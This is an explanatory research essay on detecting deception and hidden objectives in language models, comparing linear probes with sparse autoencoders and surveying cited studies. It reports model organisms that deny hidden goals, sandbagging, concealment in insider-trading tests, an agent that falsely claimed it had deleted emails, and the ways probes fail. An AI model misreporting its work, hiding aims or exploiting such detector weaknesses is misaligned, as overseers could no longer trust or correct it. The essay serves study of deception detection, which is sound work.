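# How far deception detection in AI models depends on general-purpose interpretability tools

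## The claim that auditing for deception adds little to AI capabilities, and the objection to it

Deception detection in AI means finding out whether a model is stating or implying something that it internally represents as false, or is concealing what it is doing. A hidden-objective audit is a broader investigation of whether a model pursues an aim that its developers did not intend and that it does not disclose. Researchers working on either problem often examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, as well as the answer itself. Supporters say this work advances safety while adding little to AI capabilities, since detecting a model's lies does not make the model more capable. Critics reply that the audits rely on general-purpose tools that people who build models can also use.

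In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The tests included a broad assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how far its aims and conduct match what its developer intended. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on the card, Anthropic's staff used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Some entries had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An auditor who wonders whether the model is hiding something can check whether those entries become active while it works.

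Sparse autoencoders, however, are not trained to look for manipulation in particular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes them as extracting millions of features without supervision, on whatever subjects the model represents. An auditor looking only for deception therefore relies on a catalogue of features from the whole model. The dispute is over who else can use that catalogue, and whether their use of it should be attributed to the audit.

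How much auditing for deception adds to AI capabilities affects how readily rivals can share the research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) argues that rival companies and countries can often share findings from safety research while losing little or no competitive advantage, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. This is much harder to argue for research that also helps with building models.

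### What an auditor can look at

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model holds a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, a standard layer ℓ does this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

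Here h(ℓ−1) is the vector from the layer below. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information accumulated at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a prediction of the next token. These vectors are the model's activations, which it computes anew for each prompt using its weights, the numbers set during training that stay the same for every prompt.

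Interpreting activations is harder than obtaining them. A single number in the vector often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, so one cannot look up the number for "lying". Most of the tools in dispute are meant to turn raw vectors into something a person can recognise.

With black-box methods, the auditor studies a model using only its inputs and outputs. The auditor asks questions, compares answers across situations and reads transcripts, including any reasoning the model writes out. With white-box methods, the auditor also reads the model's activations, or changes them to see whether its behaviour changes. This requires access that an outsider using a chat window does not have.

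The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for looking inside models in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), on the grounds that a model which keeps up a consistent false story across many situations must somewhere represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing it. The team concedes that a model could also learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, in which case there may be much less to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report a stronger version of the argument for looking inside models. This version, common in the field, holds that only interpretability can help, because a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model.

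### Lies and hidden objectives

The FAR.AI team defines a lie detector as a classifier that takes a statement and determines whether it is a lie, rather than a mistake, for the model in question. Smith and colleagues want to detect something narrower, strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in somebody to bring about some outcome. They contrast a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice, which is probably carrying out a trained response, with an agent that does badly on a test because it reasons that a poor score will get it deployed.

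A model can pursue a hidden objective without lying. The FAR.AI team built a model that works the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics and convincingly denies having this goal unless the questioner supplies a password. Its physics answers could all be true, leaving a lie detector nothing to flag. The model lies only when someone asks about the goal. If a detector caught that denial, the auditor would learn that the model is hiding something, but not what.

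*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they first take the network apart and then try to work out what each part does. An auditor looking for lies can start with the concept because she can write examples of honest and dishonest statements, but she can't write examples of an objective she hasn't thought of. Hidden-objective audits therefore seem much more likely than lie detection to need general tools.

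### The low-spillover claim

Capability spillover is the amount by which safety research also makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper or faster to build. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for the resulting increases in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They argue that research clearly improves safety when it makes a model safer without making it more capable, but that the overall effect is unclear when it does both, because greater capability can help or harm safety. They recommend that researchers measure both safety and capabilities and try to improve the balance between them.

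A lie detector does very well by this measure because it produces a score from a finished model without changing the model's weights or its results on any benchmark.

Hendrycks made much the same point in a 2022 post that he co-wrote for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. According to the post, work on fixed models in the related field of anomaly detection largely avoids improving capabilities as a side effect. The post also gave a favourable assessment of honesty research, because honesty concerns whether a model asserts what it believes, whereas making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate. It added that insights from transparency research had not helped anyone improve a model. That finding predates the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, so it cannot be assumed to still hold.

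Even then, the claim had exceptions. The post acknowledged that lie detection could uncover knowledge hidden in a model, which might let someone elicit more advanced behaviour from it. The argument that relies on the model staying fixed also fails once a developer uses the detector as a training signal, as Smith and colleagues suggest one might. Training then changes the weights, so someone has to measure the capabilities again.

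### The objection

Critics accept that the detector does not change the benchmark scores. Their objection is about how the detector was developed.

1. To find deception or hidden objectives in capable models, auditors need general-purpose infrastructure: tools, trained artefacts, computing systems and skills that reveal any property of a model.
2. The same infrastructure and skills help developers to build models that are better, cheaper or quicker to make.
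3. Auditing is part of the reason why the infrastructure exists, or why it is as good as it is.
4. So auditing adds to capabilities by way of its tools, and its low spillover holds only on paper.

The conclusion does not follow from step 2 alone. A forensic accountant may need spreadsheets to do her job, but she is not responsible for everything else that people do with them. Step 3 fills this gap, and it raises the separate problem of how much of a shared tool's effect to attribute to the audit.

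Step 1 is less secure than it looks. If the argument about the capable schemer is right, auditors must look inside the model, but it doesn't follow that they need a dictionary of everything they might find there. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict one labelled property, also uses the model's internals and requires far less. The 2022 post records a similar criticism of transparency research, that people who care about deception could work on detecting it directly.

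The field's stated goals, at least, support step 2. Sharkey and colleagues list better inference and better training among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. They also mention improved network design as a practical goal in their definition of understanding a network. However, they say the field is still far from achieving most of its aims.

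Hendrycks and Mazeika's own advice is compatible with the objection. They tell researchers to measure whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, which on a literal reading includes reuse by other people. But the measurements they propose, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet or reward in Atari games, would capture only the immediate effect on a model, and not, for example, three months of debugging that a dictionary saved another team.

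### Kinds and degrees of dependence

Step 3 looks different depending on how the audit uses its tools. Sometimes the auditor only uses existing ones. For example, she downloads a published dictionary for an open model, runs some transcripts through it and reads off the active entries. The dictionary may have helped a dozen companies, but it would have helped them without her audit.

Auditing can also create demand for better tools. AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks for ways to tell when AI systems are lying. It also asks for ways to get similar value from sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the cost or effort. If someone succeeds, everyone can benefit from the saving. The objection has force for induced work, meaning work that would have happened later or not at all without the demand from auditing.

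Auditing for deception can also add to capabilities through the people it trains. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks with their survey so that readers could reproduce key findings and build intuition through practice. The interpretability company Goodfire runs a fellowship programme, and in February 2026 it published an educational post on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. In the same month it announced a funding round under the title *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. An engineer who learns to handle activations at that scale to look for deceit keeps the skill when she changes jobs. This spillover is probably the hardest kind to measure, because no artefact is transferred.

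How strongly an audit depends on a tool is determined by what would happen if the auditor had the same time and budget but not the tool. If she could no longer reach the finding, the audit needs the tool. If she would reach it more slowly or with less confidence, the tool helps but isn't necessary. If nothing would change, the audit doesn't depend on the tool, even though she used it. Knowing only that a team used a sparse autoencoder and found a model's hidden aim doesn't help distinguish between these cases, because it fits all three equally well.

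Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are sometimes needed, most of all for identifying intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, for showing that a capability is absent, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. They also think these methods take a lot of computing and researchers' time and slow down iteration, and so regard them as a complement to lighter methods. Their argument concerns what each method could establish in principle, and it leaves open how often an actual audit cannot proceed without mechanistic methods.

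### The stack behind a verdict

The tools form a stack in which each layer depends on those below it. The bottom layer is access to the model, which means permission to query it and, for white-box work, either the weights or an interface that exposes the activations. The second layer is stored activations, collected by running text through the model and saving the vectors. A sparse autoencoder then learns a dictionary of features from these activations. The features have no names, so the next layer is labels, short descriptions of what each feature responds to, which language models can help write. An attribution graph uses the labelled features as nodes and maps which of them caused which others, and finally the output, on a single prompt. The top layer is the verdict that the model lied or that it pursues a particular aim.

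Few detectors use every layer.

| Kind of detector | Model access | Stored activations | Dictionary | Feature labels | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning and reading transcripts (black-box) | Queries only | No | No | No | No |
| Linear probe | Internals | Yes, from examples labelled honest or deceptive | No | No | No |
| Language model trained to describe activations | Internals | Yes, to train the describing model | No | No | No |
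| Search through sparse autoencoder features | Internals | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attribution graph | Internals | Yes, in bulk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A linear probe produces a verdict almost directly from stored activations, skipping the middle of the stack, where most of the general-purpose tools are. Language models that describe activations also skip the dictionary, but they replace it with something comparably general, since auditors can ask them about activations on any subject.

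Only the final judgment about whether a model is deceiving is specific to deception, and general-purpose interpretability tools do not supply that judgment on their own. An active feature labelled "strategic manipulation" might mean that the model is manipulating someone, or that it is reading a novel about a manipulator. When a probe fires, Barez and colleagues would have the auditor intervene on the activations to rule out a false alarm. Smith and colleagues would also vary the prompt to change what the model believes about its situation, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. This work takes up a good part of an auditor's time, and it is hard to see how it would help a developer build a stronger model.

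## Linear probes, which need little shared machinery

If linear probes can detect deception well enough, auditors don't need general-purpose infrastructure to detect it, and the first step of the critics' objection fails. Much of the recent work starts from a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025).

### Building a probe

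The training examples come in pairs that differ only in an instruction to be honest or dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 recipe, in which researchers take a simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, and present it twice as the model's own reply. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The replies are identical, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

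The researchers run both copies through the model and save the activations from one layer at each token of the reply, except the last five. The saved activations stop at about "The blue whale is the", before the word "largest" or "smallest" appears, so the probe can't learn whether the fact is true and has to rely on whatever the instruction changed.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, turns these activations into a detector. If h is the activation at one token, the probe computes

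p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability of deception. One can also think of w as a direction in the space of activations, with the score measuring how far h lies along it. Training chooses w and b to minimise

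average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. The average grows when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because a few hundred sentences constrain thousands of weights only loosely, and many different directions will separate the training examples perfectly. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, who followed the 2025 recipe closely, trained on 306 pairs and set λ to 10.

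A reply has many tokens, so the auditor averages the probe's scores across them to get one score. Auditors usually set the threshold for raising an alarm by scoring many harmless replies and picking the value that only 1% of them exceed. Casademunt and colleagues used 10,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers.

### The parts list

In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model used in much of this research, an activation has 8,192 numbers. A probe on one layer therefore has 8,193 parameters including the constant, or about one for every 8.5 million in the model. The training set is also small. Even if each of the 612 replies in its 306 pairs contributed ten tokens, the saved activations would take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Lies* that using a trained probe takes one dot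 product per reply and no extra run of the model.

The auditor needs activations she can read, examples labelled honest or deceptive, and some harmless text, but no dictionary, feature labels or graph.

Access to the activations, however, is general-purpose. Al Zami and colleagues read Llama's activations through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a remote service that runs large models for researchers and could also be used to study anything else in the model. A developer auditing its own model already computes the activations whenever the model runs, so it only needs a way to save them.

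The low compute needs of probes matter little if asking the model to judge its own answers works just as well. Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, which often give false answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. They asked each model to classify its own answers as though another model had written them, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model given the same task. Probes nearly matched self-classification on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one. They were faster and used less compute, because the models often had to write long responses to reach a judgement.

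### Ranking lies and catching them

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers above lies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but someone who deploys a probe has to choose one, and will care about the false-alarm rate (the share of honest answers it flags) and the share of lies it catches.

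Natarajan and colleagues report that the 2025 probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading, where a model acting as a trader may conceal its use of inside information, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on some tasks. Goldowsky-Dill's team also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and report in *Did you lie?* that they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so it does not affect how the probe ranks replies.

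A probe can easily rank lies above most honest answers and still catch few of them at a low false-alarm rate. For example, a probe that scores every lie above 97% of honest answers and below the other 3% has an AUROC of 0.97, but it catches no lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and music applications. Each task included a source of pressure, such as an official-looking notice or a corrupted file. A language-model judge compared each model's report to the user with what the model had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all of them. The researchers trained probes to detect falsification (false claims), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording), then tested them on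 real runs by Gemini models.

| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% setting | Caught at 2% setting | Caught at 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification only | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three kinds | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification test had 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. The probe caught 7 of the 37 at the strictest setting, 21 at the middle one and all of them at the loosest. Most of the deceptive runs scored higher than nearly all the honest material, but few scored higher than the highest-scoring 1% of that material.

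Even these figures probably overstate the probe's performance. Zhang and colleagues counted catches per run but false alarms per turn, and a run lasted 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of 16-turn runs, though in practice they may cluster in fewer runs. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini's runs. The probe could therefore pick up signs of deception in the text, but had no access to anything Gemini represented and didn't write down.

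Al Zami and colleagues found a starker case in a test where Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. A probe modeled on the 2025 one ranked these lies well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary Alpaca replies, it caught none of the 139 lies. This may be partly because scores on one kind of text aren't comparable with scores on another, so the researchers also set the threshold using each test's own honest answers. With those thresholds, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any of four models.

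Even a 1% false positive rate is high for monitoring at scale. A service that handles a million honest replies a day would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate, and lowering the rate would mean missing more lies.

### What a probe picks up besides lying

Probes also fail when they respond to something that merely accompanied deception in the training examples, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on the model Gemma 2 9B, varying the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions, the layer, the set of facts and the choice of tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in results, while each of the other factors explained less than 3%.

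The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing its score. They also built synthetic tests for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds. They conclude that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it is worried about and train a probe for that.

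Layer choice can matter more than the analysis by Natarajan's team suggests. On the hazardous-question test, Al Zami and colleagues used the same training recipe at two layers of Llama and got an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Natarajan's team compared only three layers, so the small effect they found for layer choice probably doesn't generalise to every test.

Role-play is a particular problem for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to act as characters who reject basic facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, the 2025 instruction-pair probe separated the characters' false answers from a normal assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But every false reply followed a character prompt and no true reply did, so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart.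 When the researchers placed both kinds of reply after the same character prompt, the score fell to 0.438, which is worse than guessing.

One likely reason is that the probe had learned to detect disobedience. In another of their tests, the model is told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets and must choose between "(13)", which is correct but badly formatted, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The 2025 probe scored 0.170 on such questions, and seven of the eight earlier probes they tested scored below chance. Training on instructions to be honest or to deceive makes this confusion more likely, because a model that tells the truth after being told to deceive is also disobeying.

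Whether the role-play result counts as a failure depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when a user has asked it to play a flat-earther. They justify this definition by the harm that false content can do. Someone who only wants to detect strategic deception might not mind if a probe ignores the flat-earther, but would still have to worry about the bracket result.

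Better training examples fixed much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on plain facts and added questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, to separate obedience from truth. It scored 0.976 with the shared character prompts and 1.000 on the brackets test. The perfect score isn't surprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confusion. They expect that other confusions remain. The gain on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters of this kind.

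*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) supports the same diagnosis. Truth probes trained only on contexts where the model was complying scored near zero in its deceptive test setting, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. The activations contained the information, but the narrow training set had given the probe the wrong direction. In both studies, labelled data fixed the problem, and an auditor can write such data without knowing anything about the model's other features.

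### More examples and larger probes

Models that have learned to lie through training are a harder test for detectors than models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to test detection methods. Each discussed its hidden behaviour in its private reasoning but denied it in its answer. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) of 0.81 to 0.85 when the researchers told ordinary models to lie. On the model organisms, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only organisms whose beliefs showed up there.

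Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reported far better results. The team at FAR.AI assembled 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether it contains a claim that the model has reason to know is false. About three quarters came from existing datasets, to which the team added follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" with true or false replies. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript, so the labels hold for any competent model and other teams can reuse them.

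Researchers tested four probe designs on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a second one. After each action, they added a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "yes" and then "no" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of environments and 98.0% in another. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and cost much more to run. The gap was wider at low false-alarm rates, where it matters most. On one large Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than the comparison monitor.

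These headline scores come from designs more complex than a plain linear probe. The simplest of the four averages six linear probes, one for each of six layers, and has 49,158 parameters in a model with activations the size of Llama's. The largest is a small neural network with millions of parameters. On most of the larger models, the simplest design came within 0.05 of the best AUROC. The exception was Kimi K3, where it scored 0.89 and the two strongest designs scored 0.98. The added complexity therefore sometimes helps a good deal, but even the largest probe has no dictionary or feature labels. But the team did adapt one of the strongest designs from a private software library at the company Goodfire.

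Accuracy also kept improving as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off, which suggests that the supply of labelled falsehoods limits accuracy. A collection of labelled falsehoods is a shared resource, but it has much narrower uses outside honesty research than a catalogue of everything a model represents.

The team also tested its probes on seven of Cooney's organisms and one of its own. For five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true denials with AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7%. This doesn't directly contradict Cooney's results, because a badly placed threshold can lower balanced accuracy without affecting AUROC. A much simpler method did just as well on these organisms, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8% for the largest probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared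 the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying that it had lied. This method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

### The aim nobody has thought of

In all of the hidden-goal tests, the questioner already knew which goal to ask about. When asked about computer chips, FAR.AI's model organism steers the conversation towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, but only if its instructions say that the user is a business customer. If asked about this goal under those instructions, the model denies having it, and the probe catches 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions say that the user is on the free tier, the probe catches only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal in the free-tier setting, so its denial there would not be a lie.

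So an auditor would have to guess both the aim and the circumstances that bring it out. Because probes take so little compute, she could list very many possible aims and probe the model's denial of each. But the list would have to include the right aim, because she couldn't identify it from a high score on a general denial. Finding an unlisted aim requires a different kind of investigation.

### Where general tools come back in

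General tools could also make a probe more reliable by helping the auditor see which directions in the activations to trust. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried a simple version of this on Llama 3.1 8B, training on role-playing scenarios and testing on insider trading and sandbagging. They used principal component analysis, a classical statistical method, to find the directions along which the training activations vary most. For each of the top 100 directions, they showed a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. They then trained a probe on the 19 directions with the best ratings.

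On reports about insider trading, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881. A search that could use the test answers reached 0.929, so the descriptions achieved most of the available improvement. On sandbagging, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, while the search reached 0.832. The results cover one small model and one training set. The method borrows the idea of having a language model label internal directions, but it works without a trained dictionary. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder only for a separate check of which components were easiest to interpret.

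The evidence for using the dictionary itself is weaker. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on dictionary features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to deception. They tested whether adding dictionary-based probes to the ordinary methods one could choose from improved results. With plentiful data, the results got slightly worse. There was no average gain with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where a dictionary of meaningful concepts should have an advantage. Logistic regression also did better than the dictionary-based probes when the test examples differed from the training ones.

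The same team tried using feature labels to remove suspicious features, much as Yoo and Skapars did with components. They tested this on three tasks chosen because dictionary-based probes did badly on them. AUROC improved by 0.024 and 0.052 on two, while the third seemed to need all its features. Dictionaries may have improved since early 2025. Still, showing that a deception probe needs one would require a gain over a probe with better examples, which would be hard to achieve given von Klinski's improvement from 0.438 to 0.976.

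General tools have been more useful for working out why a probe failed. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' model organisms was trained to do badly on maths questions in English, and the probe barely separated its denials from honest ones (63%). The researchers examined this organism with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and found signs that it didn't believe it had the goal when asked. The oracles added confidence to a conclusion that a simple experiment also supported. When the researchers put an example of the bad maths into the conversation, the probe's score rose to 93%.

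### How much of the premise survives

The first step of the critics' argument is mostly wrong for deception that the auditor can describe and illustrate. She needs general-purpose access to activations and a good set of labelled examples specific to that deception. Skill at training probes carries over to other work, but logistic regression is textbook material that a developer can use without waiting for a deception audit.

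A critic can fairly say that probes aren't good enough. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, and the larger probes of October 2026 still separate some organisms poorly. But these failures give auditors a reason to build a heavier tool, such as a dictionary, only if it does better on the same question. In the comparisons so far, more varied examples have helped far more than dictionaries have, and simply asking the model has sometimes worked as well as either.

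Deception detection depends more on general-purpose interpretability tools when the goal is to find hidden objectives that nobody has thought to ask about. A catalogue of a model's features looks most useful for this task, which is a much smaller part of the field than the phrase "detecting deception" suggests.

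## Sparse autoencoders and the labelling of their features

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder without examples of what she is looking for. If its features have labels, she can read the labels of those active on a transcript and see whether anything looks out of place. But first somebody has to build and label a dictionary of whatever the model represents, most of which has nothing to do with deception.

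### From an activation to a short list

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an activation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the standard form. With h for the activation at one token, as in the probe formula, it is

z = S(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

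Each row of the matrix W_enc works like the direction w in a linear probe and gives one feature a score. An encoder with 65,536 rows resembles 65,536 probes running at once, but trained without labelled examples. The sparsity rule S sets most of the scores to zero, and z holds the result. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their values in z, and the total, ĥ, should be close to h.

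Suppose three features are active on a token, standing for French text, invoices and a request for secrecy, with strengths of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.2. If their directions are d₁, d₂ and d₃, then

ĥ = 4.0 d₁ + 2.5 d₂ + 1.2 d₃ + b_dec

Real lists are longer. In one set of experiments, Chanin trained dictionaries with 50 or 100 active features per token.

A network with more features than the activation has numbers could copy h exactly by using a great many of them at once, and nobody would learn anything from the result. Researchers prevent this in two main ways. The older one adds a penalty to the training loss:

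loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second grows with the total strength of the active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Here S only replaces negative scores with zero. Training also holds the columns of W_dec to a fixed length, because otherwise the strengths could shrink and the columns grow to compensate, which would lower the penalty without switching any feature off.

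The TopK rule controls the length of the list directly. S keeps only the k highest scores, so the loss needs just its first term. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.

Neither loss measures whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that the features that reconstruct activations most sparsely will also be the concepts the model uses. Experiments testing this have had mixed results.

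### Size and training data

Llama 3.3 70B's activations each contain 8,192 numbers, so a dictionary of 65,536 features has eight features for each number. Each of the dictionary's two matrices holds 65,536 × 8,192 weights, or about 537 million. With the constants included, the dictionary has 1.07 billion weights, about 131,000 times as many as a linear probe on the same layer. Dictionaries of this size for all 80 of Llama's layers would have about 86 billion weights, more than the model itself. Auditors can avoid this by using a dictionary for only one layer.

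Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their largest runs used 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web text. They streamed the text through the language model, drew training batches from a temporary buffer and used each activation once instead of storing it. This saves disk space, but the model still has to process all the text.

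| For one layer of a Llama-sized model | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8,193 | About 1.07 billion |
| Training activations | About 6,000 | 500 million |
| Space to store them, at two bytes per number | About 100 megabytes | About 8.2 terabytes |
| Labels needed before training | Honest or deceptive, for every example | None |
| Labels needed after training | None | One for each of 65,536 features |

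The last two rows matter most for the dispute. A person decides what a probe should detect before training it, whereas people find out what a dictionary contains only after it has been trained.

### Why a dictionary can't cover deception alone

The loss makes it difficult to save effort by training a small dictionary only on deceptive text. An activation carries everything the model represents at a token, including the language, the subject, the grammar and perhaps the fact that the statement is false, and any part the dictionary leaves out adds to the error. Even a dictionary trained only on lies would therefore give most of its features to things that lies share with other text. It might also miss deception itself, because anything present in every training activation can end up in the constant b_dec, where no feature represents it.

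Choosing the text to train a sparse autoencoder on is a more basic problem. An auditor who doesn't know a model's hidden objective has no grounds for leaving out any subject. A feature dictionary meant to find unknown objectives therefore has to be general, so it will also include features for subjects such as tax law and Python errors.

An auditor may know the setting in which a model works without knowing what the model is trying to do, and could then use a dictionary trained for that setting. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on clinical questions and answers. These explained up to 20% more of the variation in the model's activations on medical text than dictionaries trained on broad text did, and many of their features matched clinical concepts.

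In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task closer to auditing, which was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes did better, though specialising the autoencoders for chat data closed about half of the gap. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but it kept them as a tool and had found them fairly helpful for spotting faults in datasets.

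This result agrees with the 113-task comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, and it counts against using a dictionary for a concept that researchers can illustrate with examples. It provides little evidence about unknown aims, since the team had chosen harmful intent in advance. Google DeepMind did not abandon dictionaries, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of them for its Gemma 3 models.

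Dictionaries trained on a single domain weaken the claim that auditors need a catalogue of all of a model's features. An auditor of coding agents could probably train a sparse autoencoder on coding transcripts and get better features with less compute. But a dictionary of everything a model represents while it writes code would also interest anyone who wants to build a better coding model, so narrowing the domain might not much reduce the spillover into capabilities work.

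### How features get their labels

A newly trained dictionary is a numbered list of unlabelled directions. Labelling 65,536 of them by hand would take too long, so language models do most of the labelling. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, which researchers first developed for single neurons.

First, a program runs a large body of text through the model and records the passages on which each feature is active. Tian and colleagues used two million tokens and kept 15 passages per feature, ten with the strongest activation and five from a sample weighted by strength. Each passage included ten tokens on either side of the active one. The passages for a dictionary of 65,536 features would total about 20 million tokens.

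A language model then reads the passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. To test the description, a second language model sees only that description and some new passages, and predicts which of them will activate the feature. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score. Researchers often add further evidence by listing the words that the feature makes the model under study more likely to produce. For example, Anthropic's staff found a feature that raised the probability of "Russia" and "Moscow".

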